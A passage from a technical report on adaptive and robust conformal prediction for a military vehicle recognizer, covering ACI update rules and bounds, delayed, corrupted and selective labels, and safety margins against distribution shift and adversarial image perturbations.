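ACI keeps a working error rate $\alpha_t$, which it uses in place of the target $\alpha$ to set the threshold for case $t$. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it contained it. The next working rate is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where the step size $\gamma$ controls how fast the threshold moves. With a target of 0.10 and $\gamma = 0.01$, each hit raises the working rate by 0.001 and each miss lowers it by 0.009, so nine hits cancel one miss. The table follows five cases for the five-label recognizer with 199 calibration images.

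| Case | Working error rate | Threshold | Result | Next working rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 180th smallest score | Hit | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 180th | Miss | 0.092 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 182nd | Miss | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 184th | Hit | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 184th | Miss | 0.075 |

Case 6 will use the 185th smallest score. If the working rate falls below 0.005, 199 calibration images are too few to set a threshold, so the set contains every label. If the rate rises above 1, the set is empty.

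As in monitoring, the developer should count each vehicle only once. Otherwise, eleven frames of one misread truck would lower the working rate from 0.100 to 0.001, and the system would report all five labels for the next vehicle.

### Proof of the long-run bound

1. The working rate can't fall below $-\gamma$. When it is negative, the set contains every label, so the next result is a hit and the rate rises. Only a miss can lower it, and a miss lowers it by less than $\gamma$ from a value of at least zero. For the same reason it can't exceed $1+\gamma$, because an empty set always misses.
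2. Adding up the first $T$ updates gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

3. Rearranged, this is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

4. Step 1 limits the numerator, so

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

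The proof uses no probability, so the bound holds even if an enemy chooses every vehicle after watching the system. But the bound shrinks slowly. With a target and starting rate of 0.10 and $\gamma = 0.01$, the average miss rate after 1,000 labelled cases is within $0.91/(0.01 \times 1{,}000) = 0.091$, or 9.1 percentage points, of the target. After 10,000 cases, it is within 0.91 points.

Most of the 9.1-point margin allows for too few misses rather than too many. The miss rate exceeds the target only if the working rate ends below its starting value, and the working rate can fall by at most 0.11. After 1,000 cases, the miss rate is therefore at most 11.1%, though it could be as low as 0.9% if the sets were needlessly large. After 100 cases, it could be as high as 21%.

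Step 1 assumes that a set with every label always contains the correct one, which is false if some vehicles aren't on the recognizer's list. Suppose 20% of vehicles are of unlisted types. Then the system misses 20% of the time even if it reports every label, and the working rate falls by an average of 0.001 per case without limit. After 1,000 cases the rate is around −1. If the unlisted vehicles then disappear, the system will keep reporting every label for roughly another 1,000 cases. A developer can prevent this long recovery by not letting the rate fall below zero.

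### The weak promise for a single engagement

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls ACI's guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because it concerns only the average miss rate over the stream. With exchangeable data, the ordinary guarantee applies to each new case. A system that ignored its images could meet ACI's long-run guarantee with a miss rate of exactly 10% by reporting all five labels for nine of every ten objects and none for the tenth, but its reports would tell an operator nothing about the objects.

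ACI responds to results, but its misses can still cluster. Step 3 applies to any stretch of cases, not just the first $T$. A stretch of $n$ cases that begins with a working rate of 0.10 can contain up to $0.1n + 11$ misses. For an engagement with ten vehicles, that limit is 12, so it allows all ten sets to omit the true label.

A run of easy targets can lead to more misses afterward. If a system correctly covers 100 easily recognized vehicles in a row, its working rate climbs from 0.10 to 0.20, its sets shrink, and it can then miss ten more vehicles without breaking the bound. An opponent could cause this by showing the system easy vehicles first. The developer can prevent it by capping the working rate at 0.10. The limit of $0.1n + 11$ misses then holds for every stretch, whenever it begins, but the sets are larger in easy conditions. The cap seems worthwhile for a military system, where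 the miss rate in the worst week matters more than the average over a year.

### Choosing the step size

A tighter formal bound is a poor reason to choose a larger step. With $\gamma = 1$, the bound after 1,000 cases is 0.19 points instead of 9.1, but a single miss would take the working rate from 0.10 to −0.80. The system would then report every label for the next nine cases, much like the useless system just described.

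The threshold adapts slowly when the step is small. Suppose dust raises the miss rate from 10% to 30% at the usual threshold, a working rate of 0.02 would bring it back to 10%, and the miss rate changes linearly between these two points. By a simplified calculation from Gibbs and Candès, with $\gamma = 0.01$ the excess miss rate halves after about 27 labelled cases, and the dust causes about $0.08/0.01 = 8$ extra misses among labelled cases before the threshold settles. If analysts label only one object in 100, that means about 800 extra misses among all objects.

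In their experiments, Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma = 0.005$. They predicted the volatility of 12 company shares and showed results for the four on which a fixed threshold had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI kept coverage near 90%, with no more variation than independent random misses would produce. It did the same for vote totals in about 3,000 American counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. However, Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over 500 trading days or 300 counties, so a failure lasting a few days would hardly change the average.

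Coverage also depended on the choice of score, and it swung much further from 90% when errors in volatility were not divided by the predicted volatility. ACI works better when the scores change little over time, so it doesn't replace the search for features that look the same in every season.

### Later methods

The best step size depends on how fast conditions change, which nobody knows in advance. The follow-up paper by Gibbs and Candès, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), runs several step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have recently worked best.

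Conformal PID control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Emmanuel Candès and Ryan Tibshirani introduced in 2023, borrows from the controllers that hold a furnace at a set temperature. Its first part, quantile tracking, moves the threshold $q_t$ directly:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha).$$

A second part responds to the running total of past errors, and a third forecasts the next scores from regular patterns, such as the time of day. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) note in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* that ACI is prone to unlimited sets after a series of misses, which quantile tracking avoids for numerical predictions. With a fixed list of labels, the two methods differ only in how quickly they reach a set containing every label. Starting from a threshold of 0.82 with $\gamma = 0.01$, quantile tracking takes 20 misses in a row, compared with 11 for ACI.

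With a fixed step, the threshold keeps moving even when conditions are stable. Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online selective conformal inference* that the chance of a miss at a given moment can then be far from the target, even with i.i.d. data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates proposed steps that shrink over time. The long-run average guarantee still holds for any sequence, and if the data turn out to be i.i.d., coverage of each new case also approaches the target. But a system that has run for a long time reacts slowly to a new shift. If the step starts at 0.05 and is divided by the square root of the number of cases, it is 0.0005 after 10,000 cases. Raising the threshold by 0.1 would then take more than 200 misses in a row.

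Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, replace the long-run average with a measure that doesn't let large sets make up for misses:

$$\text{regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{P}\big(Y_t \in C_t(X_t) \mid \text{past data}\big) - (1-\alpha)\,\Big|.$$

This measure adds up the gaps between each case's actual chance of coverage and the target. The system that reports all labels nine times and none the tenth has a gap of 10 points nine times and 90 points once, so its average gap stays at 18 points per case however long it runs.

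Their method, DriftOCP, divides the stream into rounds of 3, 9, 27 cases and so on, and sets each round's threshold from the scores of the round before. It restarts with short rounds if the miss rate in any recent stretch is too far from 10%. If conditions change abruptly $N$ times in $T$ cases, the regret grows as $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With $N$ fixed, quadrupling the number of cases therefore roughly halves the average regret per case. Liang and colleagues also prove that no method based on such scores can do substantially better in the worst case.

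This guarantee is more meaningful to an operator, but it requires independent cases and a true label after each one. The theorem's constants are also impractical. With its detection limit and a 90% coverage target, the method could not signal a change in the first 9,840 cases even if every prediction set missed the true label. It would still update its threshold each round, but a developer who wanted quick detection would have to choose a lower limit by experiment.

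### Labels that arrive late

Updating the threshold assumes that the system learns each true label before it classifies the next object. Gibbs and Candès left delayed labels as an open problem, and delays are likely in combat. A patrol may reach a vehicle hours after the system classified it, if at all.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a fixed delay. If labels arrive ten cases late, their version of ACI behaves like ten separate sequences. The first consists of cases 1, 11, 21 and so on, and its threshold is updated using only those cases. The bound is ten times as large, so it takes 10,000 cases to fall to the 9.1 points that ordinary ACI reaches after 1,000.

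A developer can do better by keeping one working rate and applying each update when its label arrives. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) takes this approach and shows that only some constants in its guarantee grow with the longest delay. The same argument applies to plain ACI. With labels up to ten cases late, the bound after 1,000 cases is still 9.1 points, but the miss rate can exceed the target by up to 1.9 points instead of 1.1.

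The threshold can still overshoot because, as *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) explains, the system makes several predictions before the effect of an update becomes visible. A system that has already corrected for dust will keep enlarging its sets as reports of earlier misses arrive.

In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations of sudden shifts, longer delays generally deepened the drop in coverage but had a less regular effect on how long it lasted. In one family of simulations, once the delay reached the time over which past errors still helped to predict new ones, updating the threshold brought little benefit and the best step size fell sharply, often to the smallest value tested. If dust comes and goes within an hour and labels arrive the next day, for example, the threshold will adjust to the previous day's conditions.

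### Labels that are wrong

ACI balances the misses that somebody reports. If some reports are wrong, the true miss rate settles at a different value. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, derive an identity from which it follows that, in the long run,

$$\text{true miss rate} \approx \alpha + \frac{\text{misses reported as hits} - \text{hits reported as misses}}{T},$$

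as long as the threshold stays within its normal range. If analysts report 50 misses in 1,000 cases as hits, the log shows a miss rate of 10% while the true rate is 15%. This is the likelier direction in military use. An analyst who sees the prediction set before labelling the object may choose a label from it, which turns a miss into a hit. A damage report based on overhead images may simply repeat the original identification.

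Random mistakes have the opposite effect. If 5% of reports are wrong at random, the reported miss rate reaches 10% when the true rate is only about 5.6%. If 10% are wrong, false misses alone bring the reported rate to 10%, and the sets grow until they contain every label. When Wang and colleagues made wrong reports more frequent on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 labels, coverage rose from 90% towards 100% and the sets came to contain nearly all the labels.

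They fix this by measuring how often the reports are wrong. The system occasionally shows a full set, which always includes the true class, or an empty one, which never does, and checks whether the report agrees. In their experiments, this kept coverage close to 90%. Deliberately showing operators empty sets would be hard to justify on a mission, so a military developer would do better to have a second analyst relabel a random sample.

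### Labels from struck objects

Suppose a force identifies vehicles only after striking them, and it strikes 200 of 1,000 objects. The struck vehicles are close and clearly visible, so the prediction sets cover 96% of them but only 80% of the other 800 objects.

| | Struck (200) | Not struck (800) | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage before updating | 96% | 80% | 83% |
| Coverage after updating on struck objects | 90% | 65% | 70% |

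In this invented example, overall coverage is too low, so the sets should grow. But the miss rate in ACI's feedback is only 4%, so its working rate rises by an average of 0.0006 per labelled case. The sets shrink until they miss 10% of the struck vehicles, by which point coverage of the others has fallen to 65%. The system's log then shows exactly 90% coverage, while true coverage has dropped from 83% to 70%.

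Updating only on struck objects can also make the sets larger. This happens if the force strikes only when the set has a single label and errors are concentrated among those objects. Humbert and colleagues simulated a two-class problem in which overall coverage met its target, but single-label sets were wrong far more than 10% of the time. When they updated the threshold only on cases with single-label sets, the error rate among those cases stayed close to 10%.

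Feedback from strikes can therefore control errors among struck objects. The proof given earlier holds for any series of cases, including those a commander picks by judgement, provided the system learns the true label of every one. But it doesn't cover objects that nobody struck, such as a launcher reported as {civilian truck}.

A rule that holds fire whenever the set includes a civilian label can also stop the updates. After a run of misses, the sets may grow until every one includes a civilian label. Strikes then stop, and no new true labels arrive to shrink the sets again. For selection rules that depend on the threshold, the theory of Humbert and colleagues includes a chance of failure, which they show is unavoidable.

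Software can create a similar bias without any strikes. In *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024), the system receives the true label only if the prediction set contains it. This happens if operators confirm a label by clicking on it and cannot enter another. A system that updates only when a label arrives would then never record a miss. Its working rate would rise by 0.001 with every click, reaching 0.30 after 200. The system has to count "none of these" as a miss. Ge and colleagues assume i.i.d. data, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends the approach to streams that change.

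### Surveillance images that analysts review later

Updating is better suited to surveillance, because the images remain available after classification and analysts can review objects that nobody attacked. An early paper by Gammerman and Vovk, *Hedging predictions in machine learning*, describes a mail-sorting centre where a human "teacher" checks postcodes read by a machine. A "slow" teacher gives the answers late, and a "lazy" one gives only some of them, such as every tenth. If the data are exchangeable, conformal predictors that learn only from the cases the teacher labels remain valid in the long run.

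When conditions change, it matters how analysts choose which images to review. Zhao and colleagues let the chance of seeing a label vary from case to case, but require it to be known and above zero, and they divide each update by it. Suppose analysts review every object whose set has three or more labels and a random one in 20 of the rest. Each result from the second group counts 20 times, because it also represents about 19 similar objects that nobody checked. With $\gamma = 0.01$, one miss in that group would lower ACI's working rate by 0.18 and fill the next sets with every label, so the developer needs a much smaller step, such as 0.0005. The target holds on average over the random choice of images, but not in every run.

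Zhao and colleagues tested the method on share prices, with only 10% of the true values visible. Small and medium step sizes kept coverage near 90% with fairly narrow prediction intervals, but the largest step size produced very wide ones. The method in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) also keeps the long-run guarantee when labels are intermittent, and it uses prior knowledge about the threshold.

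Sometimes the system either reports a set or passes the object to an analyst, and nobody checks the sets it reports. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) shows that sending a random share of cases to the analyst is enough to restore a coverage guarantee. The share is 10% for a stream of 1,000 objects and 1% for a million. For each labelled case, the method calculates how every candidate threshold would have performed, and over time it favours thresholds that cover the label with small sets.

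The guarantee is weak unless the stream is long. With 11 candidate thresholds, it allows expected coverage to fall up to 41 percentage points below the chosen level over 1,000 objects, and up to 4.1 points over a million. The guarantee also assumes that the system's reports don't affect what appears later in the stream. That is plausible for ships in a commercial port but much less so for an enemy who notices which vehicles get attacked.

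Random review is practical at surveillance volumes. If a satellite programme classifies 2,000 objects a day and analysts label a random 5%, ACI receives 100 labels a day. In the dust example, it would halve the excess misses in about a quarter of a day, plus the time the analysts take to label the objects. A unit that meets ten vehicles in an afternoon and identifies two of them would need about two weeks of such afternoons to make the same correction.

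## Adding a safety margin for unknown shifts

A force entering new territory may have no mission images for estimating weights and no true labels for updating the threshold. It can still calibrate the system more strictly than it needs to, so that coverage stays above the target if mission conditions differ somewhat. This margin protects only against shifts up to a size the developer has to assume.

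### A margin for total variation distance

Under the earlier bound, coverage falls by at most $d$, the total variation distance between calibration and mission data. A developer who needs 90% coverage can therefore calibrate at an error rate of $0.10 - d$. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, gives the same correction as a special case of a more general formula.

The table applies the safety margin to the five-label recognizer and the doubtful truck image. The 190th and 196th smallest of the 199 calibration scores are assumed to be 0.90 and 0.97, respectively.

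| Largest assumed distance | Error rate for calibration | Fewest calibration images | Threshold | Set for the truck image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9 | 0.82 | Military truck, civilian truck |
| 0.05 | 5% | 19 | 0.90 | Military truck, civilian truck |
| 0.08 | 2% | 49 | 0.97 | Both trucks, bus, tank |
| 0.10 or more | 0% | No number is enough | None | All five labels |

At a distance of 0.10, the margin uses up the whole permitted error rate, so every set has to contain every label.

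This limit is easy to exceed. At a distance of 0.05, one pair in twenty still differs even when mission cases are matched to calibration cases as well as possible. The rise in civilian trucks from 10% to 50% had a distance of 0.40. The distance is also at least as large as any change in the recognizer's accuracy, so a fall of 11 percentage points rules out this margin at a 90% target. Such falls happen even without an enemy. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites researchers who rebuilt the test sets of two standard image collections by the original procedures and found that published accuracies still dropped by 3% to 15% on one and by more than 11% on the other. The margin therefore seems best suited to any small shift that remains after class-conditional calibration has dealt with changes in the class mix.

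### Limiting how much more common hard images become

Total variation distance allows for the worst kind of replacement, in which every changed case is a miss. Cauchois and colleagues instead use a family of measures called f-divergences, which limit how much more common each kind of case can become. One member of the family, the chi-square divergence, is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \frac{\big(q(z)-p(z)\big)^2}{p(z)},$$

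where $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ are the shares of cases of kind $z$ in the calibration data and on the mission. If the system has coverage $\beta$ on data like the calibration set and the divergence is at most $r$, coverage on the mission is at least

$$g(\beta) = \beta - \sqrt{2r\,\beta(1-\beta)},$$

or zero if this is negative. The developer finds the $\beta$ for which $g(\beta)$ is 90% and calibrates at that level. The required error rate is 6.5% for $r = 0.01$, 3.9% for $r = 0.05$ and 0.8% for $r = 0.5$. (The paper prints this formula beside a definition without the factor of ½. Anyone who copies the two together will get a wider margin than necessary.)

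In the earlier smoke example, smoky images rose from 9.5% to 50% of cases. The total variation distance is 0.40, so the first margin would put every label in every set. The chi-square divergence is 0.95, which limits how much the miss rate can grow. Calibrating at an error rate of 0.48% therefore keeps misses to at most 10% after the shift. A finite threshold is then possible, but it requires at least 208 calibration images, slightly more than the 199 available.

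Like reweighting, these measures can't account for a kind of image that never occurs in the calibration data, because the divergence is then infinite. A bound on divergence suits changes in range, season or smoke when the calibration set has examples of each condition.

Cauchois and colleagues also suggest how to choose $r$. The developer uses half the calibration images to find the direction in which scores rise fastest, for example with increasing range. On the other half, the developer finds the threshold that gives 90% coverage in every band of ranges containing at least, say, a tenth of the images. That threshold implies a value of $r$. The reasoning is that future data might shift as much as the existing data already vary. The researchers call this well motivated "but still heuristic", and calibration images from a test site with little variety would lead to a margin that is too small.

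If the true shift is larger than assumed, coverage declines gradually. A system calibrated for a divergence of $r = 0.05$ has at least 87.5% coverage when the true divergence is 0.1, and at least 76.8% when it is 0.5.

These margins guard against the worst combination of changes in the images and in the link from image to label. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats the two kinds of change separately, which gives smaller prediction sets. This could help a force that has unlabelled mission images and can already measure how the images have changed.

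### Small changes to every image, large changes to a few

A new thermal camera might read slightly warmer on every image. If the old camera could never have produced those images, the total variation distance is 1, even though the recognizer may hardly be affected. In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) instead allow any image to change by a small amount, up to $\varepsilon$, and a share $\rho$ of cases to change arbitrarily. The first kind of change could represent sensor differences or light haze, and the second could represent new camouflage or unfamiliar vehicles.

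Suppose a change of size $\varepsilon$ in an image can raise a label's nonconformity score by at most $k\varepsilon$. The threshold is then

$$\hat q = S_{(m)} + k\varepsilon, \qquad m = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha+\rho) \rceil.$$

With 199 calibration images, a 90% target and $\rho = 0.04$, $m$ is 188. If the 188th smallest score is 0.88 and small changes raise scores by at most 0.03, the threshold is 0.91. On average, 94% of true labels would score 0.88 or less before the shift. Small changes can't raise those scores above 0.91, and the replaced cases add at most four percentage points of misses, so coverage is at least 90%.

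Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives the total variation margin again, so every label still enters the set once $\rho$ reaches 0.10. The small-change part depends on $k$, which describes how sharply the network's output changes with its input. If a slight change in pixels can move a softmax score from near 1 to near 0, $k\varepsilon$ is almost 1 and the sets are useless. Aolaritei and colleagues avoid this difficulty by bounding the shift in the scores directly, but a developer without labelled mission images has to guess that bound. They tested the method on handwritten digits, ImageNet and iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with real shifts, and report valid coverage and efficient sets.

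### Deliberate small changes

An opponent can alter an image in whatever way does the most harm. Such an alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, makes a network misread the image and is often too slight for a person to notice. Adversarially robust conformal prediction enlarges the prediction sets enough that they still contain the true class at the promised rate under any alteration within a stated limit.

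*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026), a US Army-funded paper on teams of robots, states that if an alteration can raise the true label's score by at most $M$, adding $M$ to the threshold preserves coverage. A true label that passed the old threshold before the alteration still passes the new one after it.

Keeping $M$ small is difficult. If the threshold is 0.82, an $M$ of 0.18 raises it to 1 and puts all five labels in every set. In 2022, Asaf Gendler and colleagues introduced a method that averages the network's scores over many copies of an image, each with random noise added. A small alteration to the image can't change this average much. Other researchers build networks whose output can change only slowly with the input.

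A guarantee against one kind of alteration may not apply to another. Gendler's method assumes a limit on the total change across the image. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) found in preliminary trials that the method lost coverage when they limited the change to each pixel instead, which can let many tiny changes add up to a large total.

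### Calibrating on altered images

Qian and Xing took the simpler approach of altering the calibration images. If the opponent's alterations have the same form and strength, calibration and test images are exchangeable again. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels, changed each pixel value by up to 8 levels on a scale of 255, and aimed for 90% coverage. They then tested the prediction sets on images with weaker and stronger alterations. Some networks had also been trained on altered images, a technique called adversarial training.

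| Alteration in training (levels) | Coverage, test at 2 levels | Coverage, test at 8 levels | Coverage, test at 14 levels | Labels per set at 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| 12 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

The ordinary network kept its coverage close to the target, but its sets contained eight of the ten labels. Random sets with the same coverage would need 8.9 labels, so these sets gave an operator almost no information. Coverage stayed between 88% and 92% for test alterations of 4 to 10 levels, which is useful when the exact strength of the alteration is unknown.

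The network trained at 12 levels scored far better, with 1.11 labels per set at 90.0% coverage, but its coverage fell to 70.7% when the alteration was weaker. This contradicts the study's theory, in which weaker alterations should be easier to withstand. A likely explanation is that the software computes each alteration from the true label, and the network learned to use the alteration as a clue to that label. A real opponent wouldn't supply that clue, so the small sets are poor evidence of robustness. A buyer should also ask for coverage on unaltered and weakly altered images, and for tests with several methods of alteration.

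Even a sound guarantee of this kind offers little protection against most military deception. Netting or a new paint scheme can change most of a vehicle's pixels by far more than 8 levels, and decoys and unlisted vehicles change the correct label. In the two-limit approach, all of these count toward $\rho$, the share of cases that may change arbitrarily, so an opponent who puts netting on half the vehicles raises $\rho$ to 50%.

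### A few hundred fresh labels

Recalibrating on labelled objects from the mission area restores average coverage, but coverage may still be very poor on the images that the shift made hard to recognize. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a second model that predicts when the recognizer will be wrong.

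1. The developer splits the fresh labelled images at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, the developer records whether the recognizer's top label was correct and trains an "audit model" to predict this. The model's inputs can include the softmax scores and the distance from the image to the original training images.
3. On the second half, the developer calibrates the sets so that coverage holds separately for images the audit model trusts and images it doesn't. This uses the method of Gibbs and colleagues for overlapping groups.

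A second version replaces the recognizer's confidence with the audit model's estimate of its accuracy. If the recognizer gives "tank" 0.97 but its estimated accuracy on such images is 60%, "tank" gets 0.60 and the other labels share 0.40.

Both versions assume that the newly labeled objects are exchangeable with those the system will classify next, so the force should label a random sample, as in an audit.

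Zhou and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which had severely altered contrast. The table compares the version that uses separate groups to standard recalibration and to retraining the network on half the fresh labels. An image is "hard" if the recognizer was right on at most a third of the 50 images most similar to it.

| Fresh labels | Method | Coverage, all images | Labels per set, all images | Coverage, hard images | Labels per set, hard images |
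|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Standard | 90.2% | 1.97 | 48.9% | 3.71 |
| 200 | Audited | 92.9% | 3.84 | 87.4% | 8.30 |
| 200 | Retrained | 91.1% | 9.14 | 90.6% | 9.16 |
| 2,000 | Standard | 90.0% | 1.93 | 45.8% | 3.55 |
| 2,000 | Audited | 90.1% | 2.70 | 80.3% | 7.33 |
| 2,000 | Retrained | 90.0% | 5.59 | 81.0% | 6.70 |

More fresh labels did not improve standard recalibration's coverage on hard images, because the method targets only average coverage. The audited sets covered many more of those images, but they contained an average of 8.30 of the ten possible labels, so they mostly showed that the recognizer couldn't identify the object. That warning is still useful, because a set of three or four labels that misses the correct one half the time looks more informative than it is. The audited sets were also larger on easy images, averaging 2.81 labels instead of 1.51 when 200 fresh labels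 were available.

The smallest trial used 200 labels, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good audit model is hard to train with very few. If a force has identified only 50 vehicles and splits them evenly, it has 25 for training the audit model, perhaps including five recognizer errors, and 25 for calibration. By the Beta formula, the standard deviation of coverage is 5.1 percentage points, compared with 4.1 if the force uses all 50 for ordinary recalibration. With so few labels, ordinary recalibration seems the better choice.

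### How wide to make the margin

A developer can't determine the right margin without mission data but can measure how much each margin enlarges the prediction sets. Measuring set size requires no true labels, so the developer can run the recognizer at several margins and record the average size at each. Suppose the average is 1.4 labels with no margin, 1.9 at a total variation distance of 0.05 and 3.6 at 0.08. A commander who has no use for sets averaging 3.6 of the five possible labels might accept the margin of 0.05, knowing that the guarantee doesn't cover larger shifts. This seems better than choosing a distance because it sounds cautious, since the commander can weigh the added protection against the larger sets.

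Larger sets can also cancel the benefit of higher coverage, because participants in the experiments described earlier generally chose less accurately from them. If the rule is to hold fire whenever a set includes a civilian label, a wide margin is safer for civilians, but users may be tempted to override a system that almost never clears a target. When planners expect a shift large enough to put every label in the set, a wider margin can't help, and the force needs labelled images from the mission area before it relies on the recognizer there.
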